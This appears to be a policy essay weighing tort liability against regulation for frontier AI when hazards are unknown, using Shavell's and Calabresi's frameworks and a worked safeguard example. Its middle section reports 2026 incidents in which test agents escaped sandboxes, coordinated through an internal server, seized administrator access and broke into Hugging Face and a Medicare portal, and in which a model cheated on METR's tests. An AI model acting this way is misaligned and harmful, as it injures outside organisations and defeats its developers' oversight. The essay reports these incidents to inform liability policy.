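# Choosing between liability and regulation when nobody knows the hazards of frontier AI

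## The choice between liability and regulation, and what shared ignorance changes

When an activity can injure outsiders, the law has two main ways to make the people who run it careful. Liability lets them go ahead and makes them pay for the harm they cause. Regulation sets rules they must meet beforehand, whether or not harm follows. Most dangerous industries, from aviation to food production, are subject to both, and since the 1970s economists have studied how best to combine them.

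Much of that work rests on the assumption that a firm knows its own risks better than any official does. That assumption is less secure for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build, because developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it or by watching what happens after release. Shared ignorance means that the developer, regulator, insurer and possible victims all lack knowledge of a hazard. In that situation, the usual reason for preferring liability is much weaker, and scholars disagree about which instrument shared ignorance favors.

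Liability and regulation both address externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who decide on an activity. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes frontier AI as a source of externalities, because a developer collects the revenue from a powerful model while strangers carry much of the risk that it will help terrorists build a biological weapon. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that customers who are harmed can take their business elsewhere, but strangers cannot put that pressure on the developer. The textbook response is to make the developer bear the cost. A tax can do this for climate change, because the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide is fairly easy to estimate in advance. Nobody can compute a comparable charge for a single decision by an AI company, so Weil concludes that developers should pay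 after the harm, when it is easier to trace to a particular system.

### Strict liability, negligence and licensing

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, has two basic rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

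Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains how strict liability and negligence affect a firm's decisions. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. A strictly liable firm bears both terms, so x* is also its cheapest choice. Under negligence the firm also chooses x*, provided that courts set the standard of reasonable care at that level, because it would face the whole of p(x)h if it spent less and gain nothing if it spent more. A court applying strict liability needs only to observe the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out x* and establish what the firm actually did, which is hard when nobody has yet settled what the best precautions are.

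Negligence also doesn't account for some of a firm's decisions. A firm that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to run a dangerous activity on a smaller scale. Shavell extends the point to anything that courts would find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development. Weil expects this gap to matter for AI. He predicts that courts will ask whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all, given how little anyone knew about making it safe.

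American tort law already covers AI developers, since everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people they foreseeably put at risk. How courts will apply that duty is much less certain. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) found little if any case law on the makers of general-purpose models. They thought a court could conceivably class frontier development as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, but noted that courts seldom add activities to that category.

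Ex ante regulation consists of public rules that apply before harm occurs, whether or not it ever does. A legislature might require certain tests or safeguards, and officials would check for them and fine companies that fell short. Licensing is a form of ex ante regulation that bars a company from releasing a model without official approval, much as a drug maker in the United States cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

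### Four determinants of the choice

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation serves society better: the difference in knowledge between private parties and the public authority, the possibility that a party could not pay in full for the harm, the chance that it would escape suit, and administrative cost.

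The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on whether the party creating a risk knows more about it than the regulator does. In an earlier paper, Shavell gives the example of a man who cuts down a tree in his garden and hits his neighbour's garage. No authority could know as much about that tree and that garage as the owner does, and liability leaves the decision with him. Regulation can have the advantage for environmental and health risks, because assessing them may take medical or ecological expertise that an agency has and a firm lacks.

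Inability to pay always weakens liability. A firm whose assets fall short of the damages is judgment-proof, and it has too little reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. The chance of escaping suit also weakens liability. Victims may be unable to trace an illness to its source, or the loss may be spread so widely that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. In an AI example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

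Administrative costs usually favor liability, because courts get involved only when somebody suffers harm, while officials have to check compliance with regulation whether or not harm occurs. Shavell (2012) bases a separate argument on this contrast in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. But lawsuits are expensive, and estimates that Shavell cites put their cost at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

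Only two of the four determinants, firms' superior knowledge and lower administrative costs, can favour liability. If firms don't know more than regulators, liability loses its main support and only the administrative savings remain.

### What the knowledge advantage is worth

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) compares liability with regulation when firms differ in the harm h that they would cause. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across firms, so it must set one standard for all of them. The best such standard suits the average firm, so safer firms take too much care and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each firm fits its care to its own risk, but it can take too little care if it might escape suit or lacks the assets to pay for the harm. A firm with assets y that faces a probability q of suit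 behaves as if the harm were only q times h, or q times y where h is larger than its assets.

In Shavell's numerical example, the harm h ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability alone does better than that standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and also at $70,000 and 65%, but the standard does better at $60,000 and 50%. In the first two cases, combining liability with regulation works better than either alone. The regulator sets a lower minimum, $70 in the first case and $76 in the second, and the threat of damages leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. Shavell also considers a version in which the regulator has information about the harm that firms lack. The larger the danger that only the regulator can see, the stricter the minimum it should impose alongside liability.

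In both versions somebody knows each part of the harm. Suppose instead that the firms know no more about h than the regulator does. They then all choose the same level of care, based on a figure reduced by their limited assets and the chance of escaping suit, while the regulator uses the full average. With the accident function from Shavell's example, firms with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of suit would each spend about $84.60, less than the $86.12 standard. Liability now does worse than regulation in the case where it had done best, though only by about 12 cents per firm. Shavell left administrative costs out of the model, so a modest saving on officials could reverse the result. Beyond this example too, when both sides work from the same estimate, any weakening of liability makes the regulator's choice of care the better one.

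This result holds only if everyone agrees on a set of probabilities to average over and nobody can learn anything more before acting. Frontier AI may not meet these conditions.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The statement that nobody knows the hazards of a model can mean at least three things, and the instruments cope with them differently.

People may know of a possible event without being able to assign it a well-founded probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, applies the term to AI and argues that the probability and severity of its risks are indeterminate. Investigators who know of a possible event can at least design a test for it or record how often it nearly happens.

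When nobody has thought of a possible hazard, a condition economists call unawareness, officials cannot write a rule against it and companies cannot test for it specifically. Tran argues that even elaborate lists of AI risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. Unawareness also complicates liability, because American tort law generally denies compensation for unforeseeable injuries. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. They think a court could still call this foreseeable, even though neither the user nor the developer predicted it. They describe foreseeability as a pliable concept, and a good deal of money could depend on how broadly judges interpret it.

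When the remedy is unknown, people can see the hazard and perhaps estimate its probability, but they do not know how to prevent it. Weil is mainly concerned with this kind of ignorance. He argues that engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so a regulator can write their knowledge into rules. Nobody knows how to make an AI system safe at arbitrarily high levels of capability, and he thinks no rules could guarantee safety short of a worldwide ban on models above some threshold. His argument is strongest against detailed prescriptive rules and weaker against licensing, because an official can withhold approval without knowing the remedy.

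### The safeguard example

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that may cause $10bn of harm. The only unknown is the probability of that harm, which is either 0.1% or 3%, and nobody knows which. A $50m safeguard would cut the probability by 80%. The developer could also run a $20m test to find out which probability is correct.

| | Probability 0.1% | Probability 3% |
|---|---|---|
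| Expected harm without the safeguard | $10m | $300m |
| Expected harm that the safeguard prevents | $8m | $240m |
| Cost of the safeguard | $50m | $50m |
| Net result of installing it | loss of $42m | gain of $190m |

The safeguard pays for itself if the true probability is above 0.625%, which lies between the two candidates. Without the test, a decision-maker could therefore spend $50m to prevent $8m of expected harm, or save $50m and leave $240m of expected harm in place. A regulator who requires the safeguard risks the first error, a net loss of $42m, while a developer who leaves it out risks the second, a net loss of $190m that would fall mostly on other people.

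The example also suggests a reply to the argument from shared ignorance, which is that two parties who know equally little may still face different costs of finding out. Before the test the developer knows no more than the regulator, but it has the model, the training records and the engineers who built it. An agency would first have to obtain access and hire people who could use it, and might well pay more than $20m for the same answer. On this view Shavell's first determinant still applies if we compare what each side could learn, and at what cost. Weil similarly argues that AI companies are best positioned to identify ways of reducing harm to third parties, from changing a system's architecture to attacking their own models to find weaknesses.

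The reply shows that a developer can find out cheaply, but the developer may still choose not to. A company that expects others to bear the $10bn has little reason to spend $20m on a test whose result might delay a release. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the question of who should weigh such costs central to accident law. The reply also applies only to hazards that somebody can name, because nobody can price a test for something no one has imagined.

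### The 2024 dispute and three possible answers

In a May 2024 article in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law has an "important, albeit subsidiary" role, and that anyone forced to choose between it and regulation should probably choose regulation. They argued that damages cannot deter a company from risking harm greater than its entire worth, and that courts may need years to settle what the law requires. Weil replied in Lawfare that summer that strict liability should be the main approach, with other instruments filling the gaps. He accepted that existing tort law deals badly with catastrophes, and proposed extra damages for near misses, in which a harm small enough to compensate reveals a risk of far larger ones.

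Both sides agreed that regulators understand the technology less well than the companies do, but they drew different conclusions. Weil concluded that an agency would make some rules too strict and others too lax, and would have to set them before anything had gone wrong, whereas a jury can study an actual failure. That helps the jury set damages, but it doesn't directly help the developer, who must still decide about the safeguard before the failure happens.

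Van der Merwe and colleagues warned against leaving that decision to each company's judgment. If liability is the only restraint, the firms most eager to release will be those that believe their models are safest, whether or not they are right. In the safeguard example, a developer convinced of the 0.1% figure would skip the $50m safeguard even if it expected to pay all damages. Weil's answer was compulsory liability insurance, so that developers would also have to satisfy a more cautious party before release. His later claim that liability can work despite disagreement about the size of the risk needs the same qualification, because even if a legislature can pass a liability statute without agreeing on a probability, each developer still has to act on its own estimate.

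Van der Merwe and colleagues also worried that strict liability could discourage innovation whose benefits go largely to the public. Weil replied that subsidies are a better way to reward such benefits than permission to impose risks. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, studied a similar problem in general terms. They assumed that society gains more from firms' activity than the firms do and that courts and regulators both make errors, and they found that adding regulation to litigation can improve matters in some circumstances. Their assumption about errors is a useful corrective to both sides of the AI debate, because a court judging a developer's care may know little more about the hazards than the agency it replaces.

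Licensing responds to shared ignorance by placing the burden of it on the developer, who may not release the model until an official is satisfied. In the safeguard example, the official could require the $20m test and, if the result was 3%, the safeguard as well. This would work even if the developer could never pay $10bn. But the official must be able to tell an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one, and Weil doubts this is possible while experts remain so divided. He adds that once a company has approval, it has little continuing reason to look for further dangers.

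Adaptive regulation uses rules designed in advance to be tightened, relaxed or withdrawn as evidence arrives. An agency might start by requiring the safeguard for all models of a certain kind and drop the requirement if experience pointed to the lower probability. Tran describes one form of adaptive regulation, the regulatory sandbox, in which firms and officials together run controlled trials that reveal risks prediction and audits miss. Adaptive regulation works only if evidence arrives before the catastrophe and the agency acts on it quickly enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubted that agencies would be quick enough, and favoured tort law partly because courts can judge each case afresh without waiting for anyone to update a rule.

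Finally, liability can make firms learn. A strictly liable developer that expected to pay would bear the cost of either mistake about the safeguard, so it would have a reason to consider the test. This incentive extends beyond any official list of precautions, because the developer also gains from discovering a hazard that no regulator has named or a remedy that nobody has yet invented. Weil regards this as the decisive advantage of strict liability over both prescriptive rules and negligence. Negligence may even discourage learning. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company may avoid investigating or documenting a risk for fear that the record will help a plaintiff prove carelessness. Their suggested fixes include a legal duty to investigate and, for certain kinds of risk, strict liability in place of negligence.

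## What developers and regulators did not know about frontier models in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, broke into outsiders' computers while its developer was testing it. Readers can check whether developers know as little about their models as everyone else does by comparing when each breach happened, when the developer noticed it and when the developer told anyone else.

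### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment designed to keep models off the open internet, and switched off its product safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Between July 11 and July 13, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship at the time.

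Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, when nobody had yet connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and on July 20 staff found in the agents' files credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21. Until July 20, Hugging Face did not know the source of the break-in, and OpenAI had not connected its own records of the source to the break-in.

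OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 also describes earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs left messages for one another on an internal software server and used it to get around the block on internet access. An internal team saw some of this around May 26. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a cyber evaluation that was using the same server, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, another alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about, and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents had found another route by the next day.

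OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This was partly because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize how much the agents were communicating.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Two were from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The researchers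 spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the dates on which it noticed each warning come largely from OpenAI itself.

One of the three investigators called the attack a major warning shot in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. One person's surprise is limited evidence, but METR had chosen this person to investigate this kind of behavior. Much about the cause was also unsettled. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants these investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the agents would have done worse under other conditions.

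### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier breach took much longer to come to light. On June 18 (June 19 in Canberra), an unreleased OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

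OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had hacked an Australian government health portal. It discovered the breach on August 11, during a review of past agent activity that followed the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Australian government systems also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

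OpenAI then took about a month to tell Australia. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office was told nine days after the email, and the public learned of the breach on September 24.

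A spokesperson attributed OpenAI's delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was more contrite at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may find more breaches.

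### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement of July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on July 23 it began going through 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of outside organizations. Anthropic began notifying the organizations on July 27 but could reach only two at first, neither of which had noticed anything. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

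The cause was a live internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, knew existed in their test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. One model continued its attack after recognizing in its written reasoning that the target was real. Another concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a third stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

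| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | July 11–13 | June 18 | From April |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Discovery by the developer | July 20 | August 11 | July 24 |
| Notice to the organization | July 20 | September 10 | July 27 |
| Notice to authorities | July 21 at the latest, through the public announcement | September 10 | July 30 at the latest, through the public post |
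| Public disclosure | July 21, by OpenAI | September 24, by the government | July 30, by Anthropic |

In all three cases the developer was ignorant at first and later knew more than the authorities did. In the Medicare case the second stage lasted about a month, long enough for shared ignorance to give way to the ordinary problem of a better-informed firm. US senators from both parties were still demanding information from OpenAI in September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

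Even before they knew anything, developers had a practical advantage over regulators because they had access to their own transcripts. Once Anthropic looked, it took a day to find events it had missed since April. No regulator could have made that search without the same access. This supports the view that developers can find out more easily than anyone else, at least about behavior that their own systems have recorded. It also shows that the advantage is of little use if developers don't search their records.

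Officials can make their own discoveries when they have access to the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4. During its own cybersecurity tests, the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

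### Three time horizons for one model

More testing does not always establish what a model can do. METR tries to summarize a model's abilities with its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and obtained three incompatible figures.

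The model often cheated, either by exploiting faults in the test or by using methods that the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. When it counted those attempts as failures, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the top of which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

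METR considered none of these figures robust. A rule that applied to models with horizons above 24 hours would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the three methods but not the third. Even a model that never cheated would be hard to classify under such a rule, because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, but it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

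METR also found the misbehavior it saw somewhat reassuring. Because the cheating was so open, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents that the company then reported, METR thought OpenAI would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. It published this assessment on June 26, eight days after an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal unnoticed and the same day that agents took control of OpenAI's internal server. METR had warned that a standard evaluation before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring. METR, an outside evaluator with unusual access, thus shared much of OpenAI's ignorance because it depended on OpenAI to tell it what had gone wrong.

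### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Biological risk raises a different measurement problem, because the harm depends on what people can do with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

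The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with any effect from models cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results leaned towards a benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and generally completed more of the intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that assistance raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect on a typical task therefore looks unlikely, but the analysis doesn't settle whether there was any effect.

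With so few successes, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% without the models and 27% with them. Specialists had thus overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, so their error wasn't only about the models.

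In the safeguard example, a $20m test reveals which of two probabilities is correct. This trial took eight weeks and still left a wide range of possible answers to a much narrower question. It did not directly measure how likely anyone is to attempt an attack, and it left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do.

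### Hazards that developers had already named

A serious objection to describing all this as ignorance is that OpenAI can hardly claim nobody had thought of a model hacking into other people's computers. On July 9, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, it published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It treated the new models as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also says it designed the sandbox's network controls to prevent unauthorized outside connections.

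The objection refutes any claim of total ignorance, but important facts remained unknown even after the class of hazard had been named. OpenAI had built the safeguards described in the system card for the public launch, and the agents in July were running without them. It found afterwards that its product setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during such evaluations more than a hundredfold. OpenAI knew how to protect its customers but had not used that knowledge to protect outsiders from its tests. This complicates any proposal to make developers investigate before release, because here the investigation itself caused the harm.

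The Hugging Face attack began as a case of Knightian uncertainty, because OpenAI knew that agents might escape but had no well-founded probability that they would. After July 5, the company did not know how to fix the problem. It had seen a breach, repaired what it could identify and restarted the evaluations, but agents escaped by another route. The scale on which the agents cooperated was closer to a case of unawareness, although staff had seen a small version of that cooperation in May.

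Anthropic's incidents also involved a known event of unknown probability, but there was a known and easy remedy, which was to check whether the test environment was connected to the internet. METR's figures and the biology trial are also examples of Knightian uncertainty, because people had identified the capabilities but could not measure them well enough to estimate the probability of harm.

The Medicare breach is the best candidate for unawareness. The agent was looking up health spending in a test unrelated to hacking, and there is little sign that anyone was watching for a break-in. But on May 8, about six weeks before the breach, another OpenAI agent had tried to break through a blocked connection while filling in a spreadsheet, so the company already had a record of an ordinary task leading to attempted hacking.

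## Who should decide when nobody knows: Calabresi's two tests

OpenAI kept its record of an agent attacking a blocked connection in its own files, where no victim or official could have read it. That is a reason to make OpenAI decide what to do about such a risk, even though the company did not know how large the risk was. Calabresi offered two tests for choosing who should bear the cost of an accident. A court can look for the party that could prevent the accident at the lowest cost, or for the party best placed to judge whether prevention is worthwhile.

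### The cheapest cost avoider

In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, Calabresi wanted to minimize the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. He proposed putting the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. He defined that party with a thought experiment in which the loss falls on an arbitrarily chosen person. The cheapest cost avoider is whoever that person would find it most worthwhile to bribe to behave differently.

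Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If the victim bears the loss, she would do better to pay the injurer anything between $5 and $50 to prevent the accident than to take the precaution herself. The injurer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider. If the two can negotiate easily, the injurer will take the $5 precaution no matter who first bears the loss. If they can't, putting the loss on the victim wastes $45, because she will take the $50 precaution instead.

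Often nobody can tell who the cheapest cost avoider is. For such cases, Calabresi advised putting the cost on whoever can most cheaply correct a mistaken allocation by bargaining, that is, by finding the cheapest cost avoider and paying it to act.

For frontier AI, this advice usually points to the developer, which already has contracts with the businesses that use its models and can hire outside evaluators. It can also reach some possible victims. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) describes how Anthropic gave a powerful model to certain parties, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Early access lets operators fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model to find them. Strangers have no comparable way to approach a developer. Services Australia could not have paid OpenAI to watch its agents more closely,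 because it did not know that one of them might enter the Medicare portal.

But bargaining corrects a mistake only if somebody notices it. Calabresi's advice therefore helps much more when people are unsure who can prevent a known accident than when they do not know whether there is anything to prevent.

### The best decider

Calabresi and Hirschoff's *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972; Spanish translation, *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*) proposed a different question for courts to ask. In negligence cases, American judges often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in the 1940s, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The court therefore has to assess all three, though Hand himself warned that in practice nobody can put figures on them.

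Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that the court decide only which party was in the best position to compare accident costs with avoidance costs and to act on the result. They still called this party the cheapest cost avoider, but "best decider" is a clearer name. The best decider pays for the accident whether or not its choice was sensible, so it saves money by preventing accidents when prevention costs less than they do, and by paying for them when prevention costs more. The court doesn't need to know which costs less, only who had better information about the risk and the alternatives, and who could have acted on it.

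One of their examples resembles the position of a frontier developer. A medicine causes 0.0001% of its users to lose a leg, and nobody can say in advance which users. A warning does little for patients who cannot tell whether they are at risk and may have no other treatment. The manufacturer cannot make the drug safer today, but it can compare the injuries with the cost of more research into a safer drug or a test that identifies the patients at risk. Patients cannot make that comparison, so Calabresi and Hirschoff would make the manufacturer pay for the injuries. If it later sold an accurate test with the drug, and patients had good substitutes, the patients might become the best deciders.

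This reasoning works even when no party knows the risk or the remedy, provided that one of them is better at finding out. It can therefore apply to very capable AI systems, which Weil points out nobody knows how to make safe. The chosen party must also be able to act, and Calabresi and Hirschoff accepted that the best analyst is not always the party best placed to do so. METR, for instance, could study GPT-5.6 Sol but had no power to stop its release. When the two abilities are split in this way, a court has to weigh one party's advantage in analysis against another's advantage in acting.

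### Knowledge before and after the event

What people know before an accident can differ greatly from what they know afterwards. *Four Tests for Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Klevorick, 1985) brought this distinction into the analysis. A court can rely on either kind of knowledge, and it can either weigh the costs itself or choose the party best placed to decide. These two choices give four possible tests.

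The difference matters in the safeguard example. Suppose the developer runs the $20m test, learns that the probability of harm is 0.1% and leaves out the $50m safeguard, but the $10bn harm happens anyway. The decision was right before release, because the safeguard would have prevented only $8m of expected harm. At trial, everyone knows that the $50m safeguard would have had an 80% chance of preventing a $10bn loss. A court that weighed the costs with hindsight would call the developer careless, but a court that considered only what was known before release would not.

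Hindsight has less effect on the choice of a best decider, because the developer had the model and could run the test whether or not harm followed. But it can still change the answer if, for example, investigators trace the harm to a customer's change to the model. A court using hindsight might then choose the customer, even though only the developer had thought about the risk before release.

Earlier knowledge must also include what a party could easily have found out. Anthropic and Irregular did not know that their test environment was connected to the internet, but they were the only parties who could have checked.

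### Applying the tests to six parties

The developer usually has the easiest access to evidence, as Anthropic's one-day search of its test records showed. It can also act on that evidence by retraining the model, adding a safeguard or delaying release. As Ramakrishnan points out, a developer can continue to monitor and correct a model after release if it keeps the model on its own servers. It loses that ability if it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior. The developer is then a good choice to decide whether to publish the weights but a poor one to deal with problems that appear later.

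A deployer, which builds the model into its own product or service, may know more than the developer about a particular use. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a copy of a model's weights and trains it further to diagnose rare diseases. If the university does this carelessly and the model misdiagnoses a patient, the university is the better decider, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. The developer may be the better decider for hazards already in the original model, because the university may be unable to find them at a reasonable cost. They have a contract, so they can also bargain over who should run which tests.

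Users know their own purposes, which a developer often has to guess. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought that someone who drives a lawnmower along a sidewalk is better placed than its manufacturer to judge whether such an unusual use is worthwhile. Likewise, a person who uses a model to steal money could prevent the theft simply by stopping. But a thief ignores the victim's loss, and may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

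Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's approach, an injured bystander could generally recover from either the manufacturer or the user if both were better placed to decide than she was. Whichever one she sued could then claim against the better decider. A developer that had to pay for harm resulting from a theft could therefore claim against the thief, though that claim might be worth little.

Possible victims know their own weaknesses. Hugging Face could inspect and repair its servers, and it noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did. It could even have been the cheapest cost avoider for an ordinary software flaw that any intruder might use. But it did not know about OpenAI's evaluations, so it could not judge their danger, and it had no power to stop them. A person who might catch an engineered disease is even less able to investigate or change the model.

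Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted courts to compare the groups that finally bear the loss, and an insurer may bear most of it. But an insurer has to get its information from the developer, and a developer that pays a fixed premium whatever it does has little reason to decide well. The insurer then has to make the $20m test a condition of cover, or charge more to a developer that refuses it, because otherwise the loss falls on a party that cannot do anything about the risk.

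A regulator bears none of the loss, so a court cannot improve the regulator's decisions by making it pay. The regulator needs legal powers, such as the power to ban a model or order a test. Calabresi and Hirschoff favored prohibitions where officials could be fairly confident that an activity was not worth its costs. Where they seriously doubted that judgment, they preferred to leave the choice to the best decider. Doubts about frontier AI are serious, but the developer may be no more certain than the regulator. The case for letting the developer decide therefore depends on whether it can learn at lower cost or fit the precaution more closely to the risk.

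Courts can choose the best decider for a whole category of accidents rather than case by case. Calabresi and Hirschoff noted that courts almost always treat people who use explosives as the best deciders, partly because arguing over rare exceptions would cost more than it was worth. In product cases, courts let a manufacturer argue that a particular user was better placed to decide. A rule for frontier AI could similarly treat the developer as the best decider for harm to strangers, with an exception for hazards that a deployer had introduced.

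*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarizes Rizzo's argument that courts lack the information to identify the cheaper cost avoider when technology is changing. He preferred strict liability without any such comparison. His objection is strong where a court has to compare the costs of untried precautions, but weaker against the best-decider test, because access and control are easier to establish. Nobody disputes that OpenAI held the records of its own agents and could have stopped its own evaluations.

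### What it is worth to find out

A party that can find out more should not always do so, because the information may cost more than it is worth. The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the party can learn it before deciding. In the safeguard example, suppose there is a 25% chance that the true probability of harm is 3%, and a 75% chance that it is 0.1%.

Installing the safeguard without testing then has an expected net gain of 0.25 × $190m − 0.75 × $42m = $16m, so someone who could not test should install it. With a test, the developer installs the safeguard only if the test shows that the probability is 3%, which gives an expected gain of 0.25 × $190m = $47.5m before the cost of the test. The difference of $31.5m is the value of the information, and all of it comes from avoiding an unnecessary safeguard when the true probability is 0.1%.

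| Net result compared with doing nothing | True probability 0.1% | True probability 3% | Average with a 25% chance of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install without testing | loss of $42m | gain of $190m | gain of $16m |
| Test for $20m, then decide | loss of $20m | gain of $170m | gain of $27.5m |
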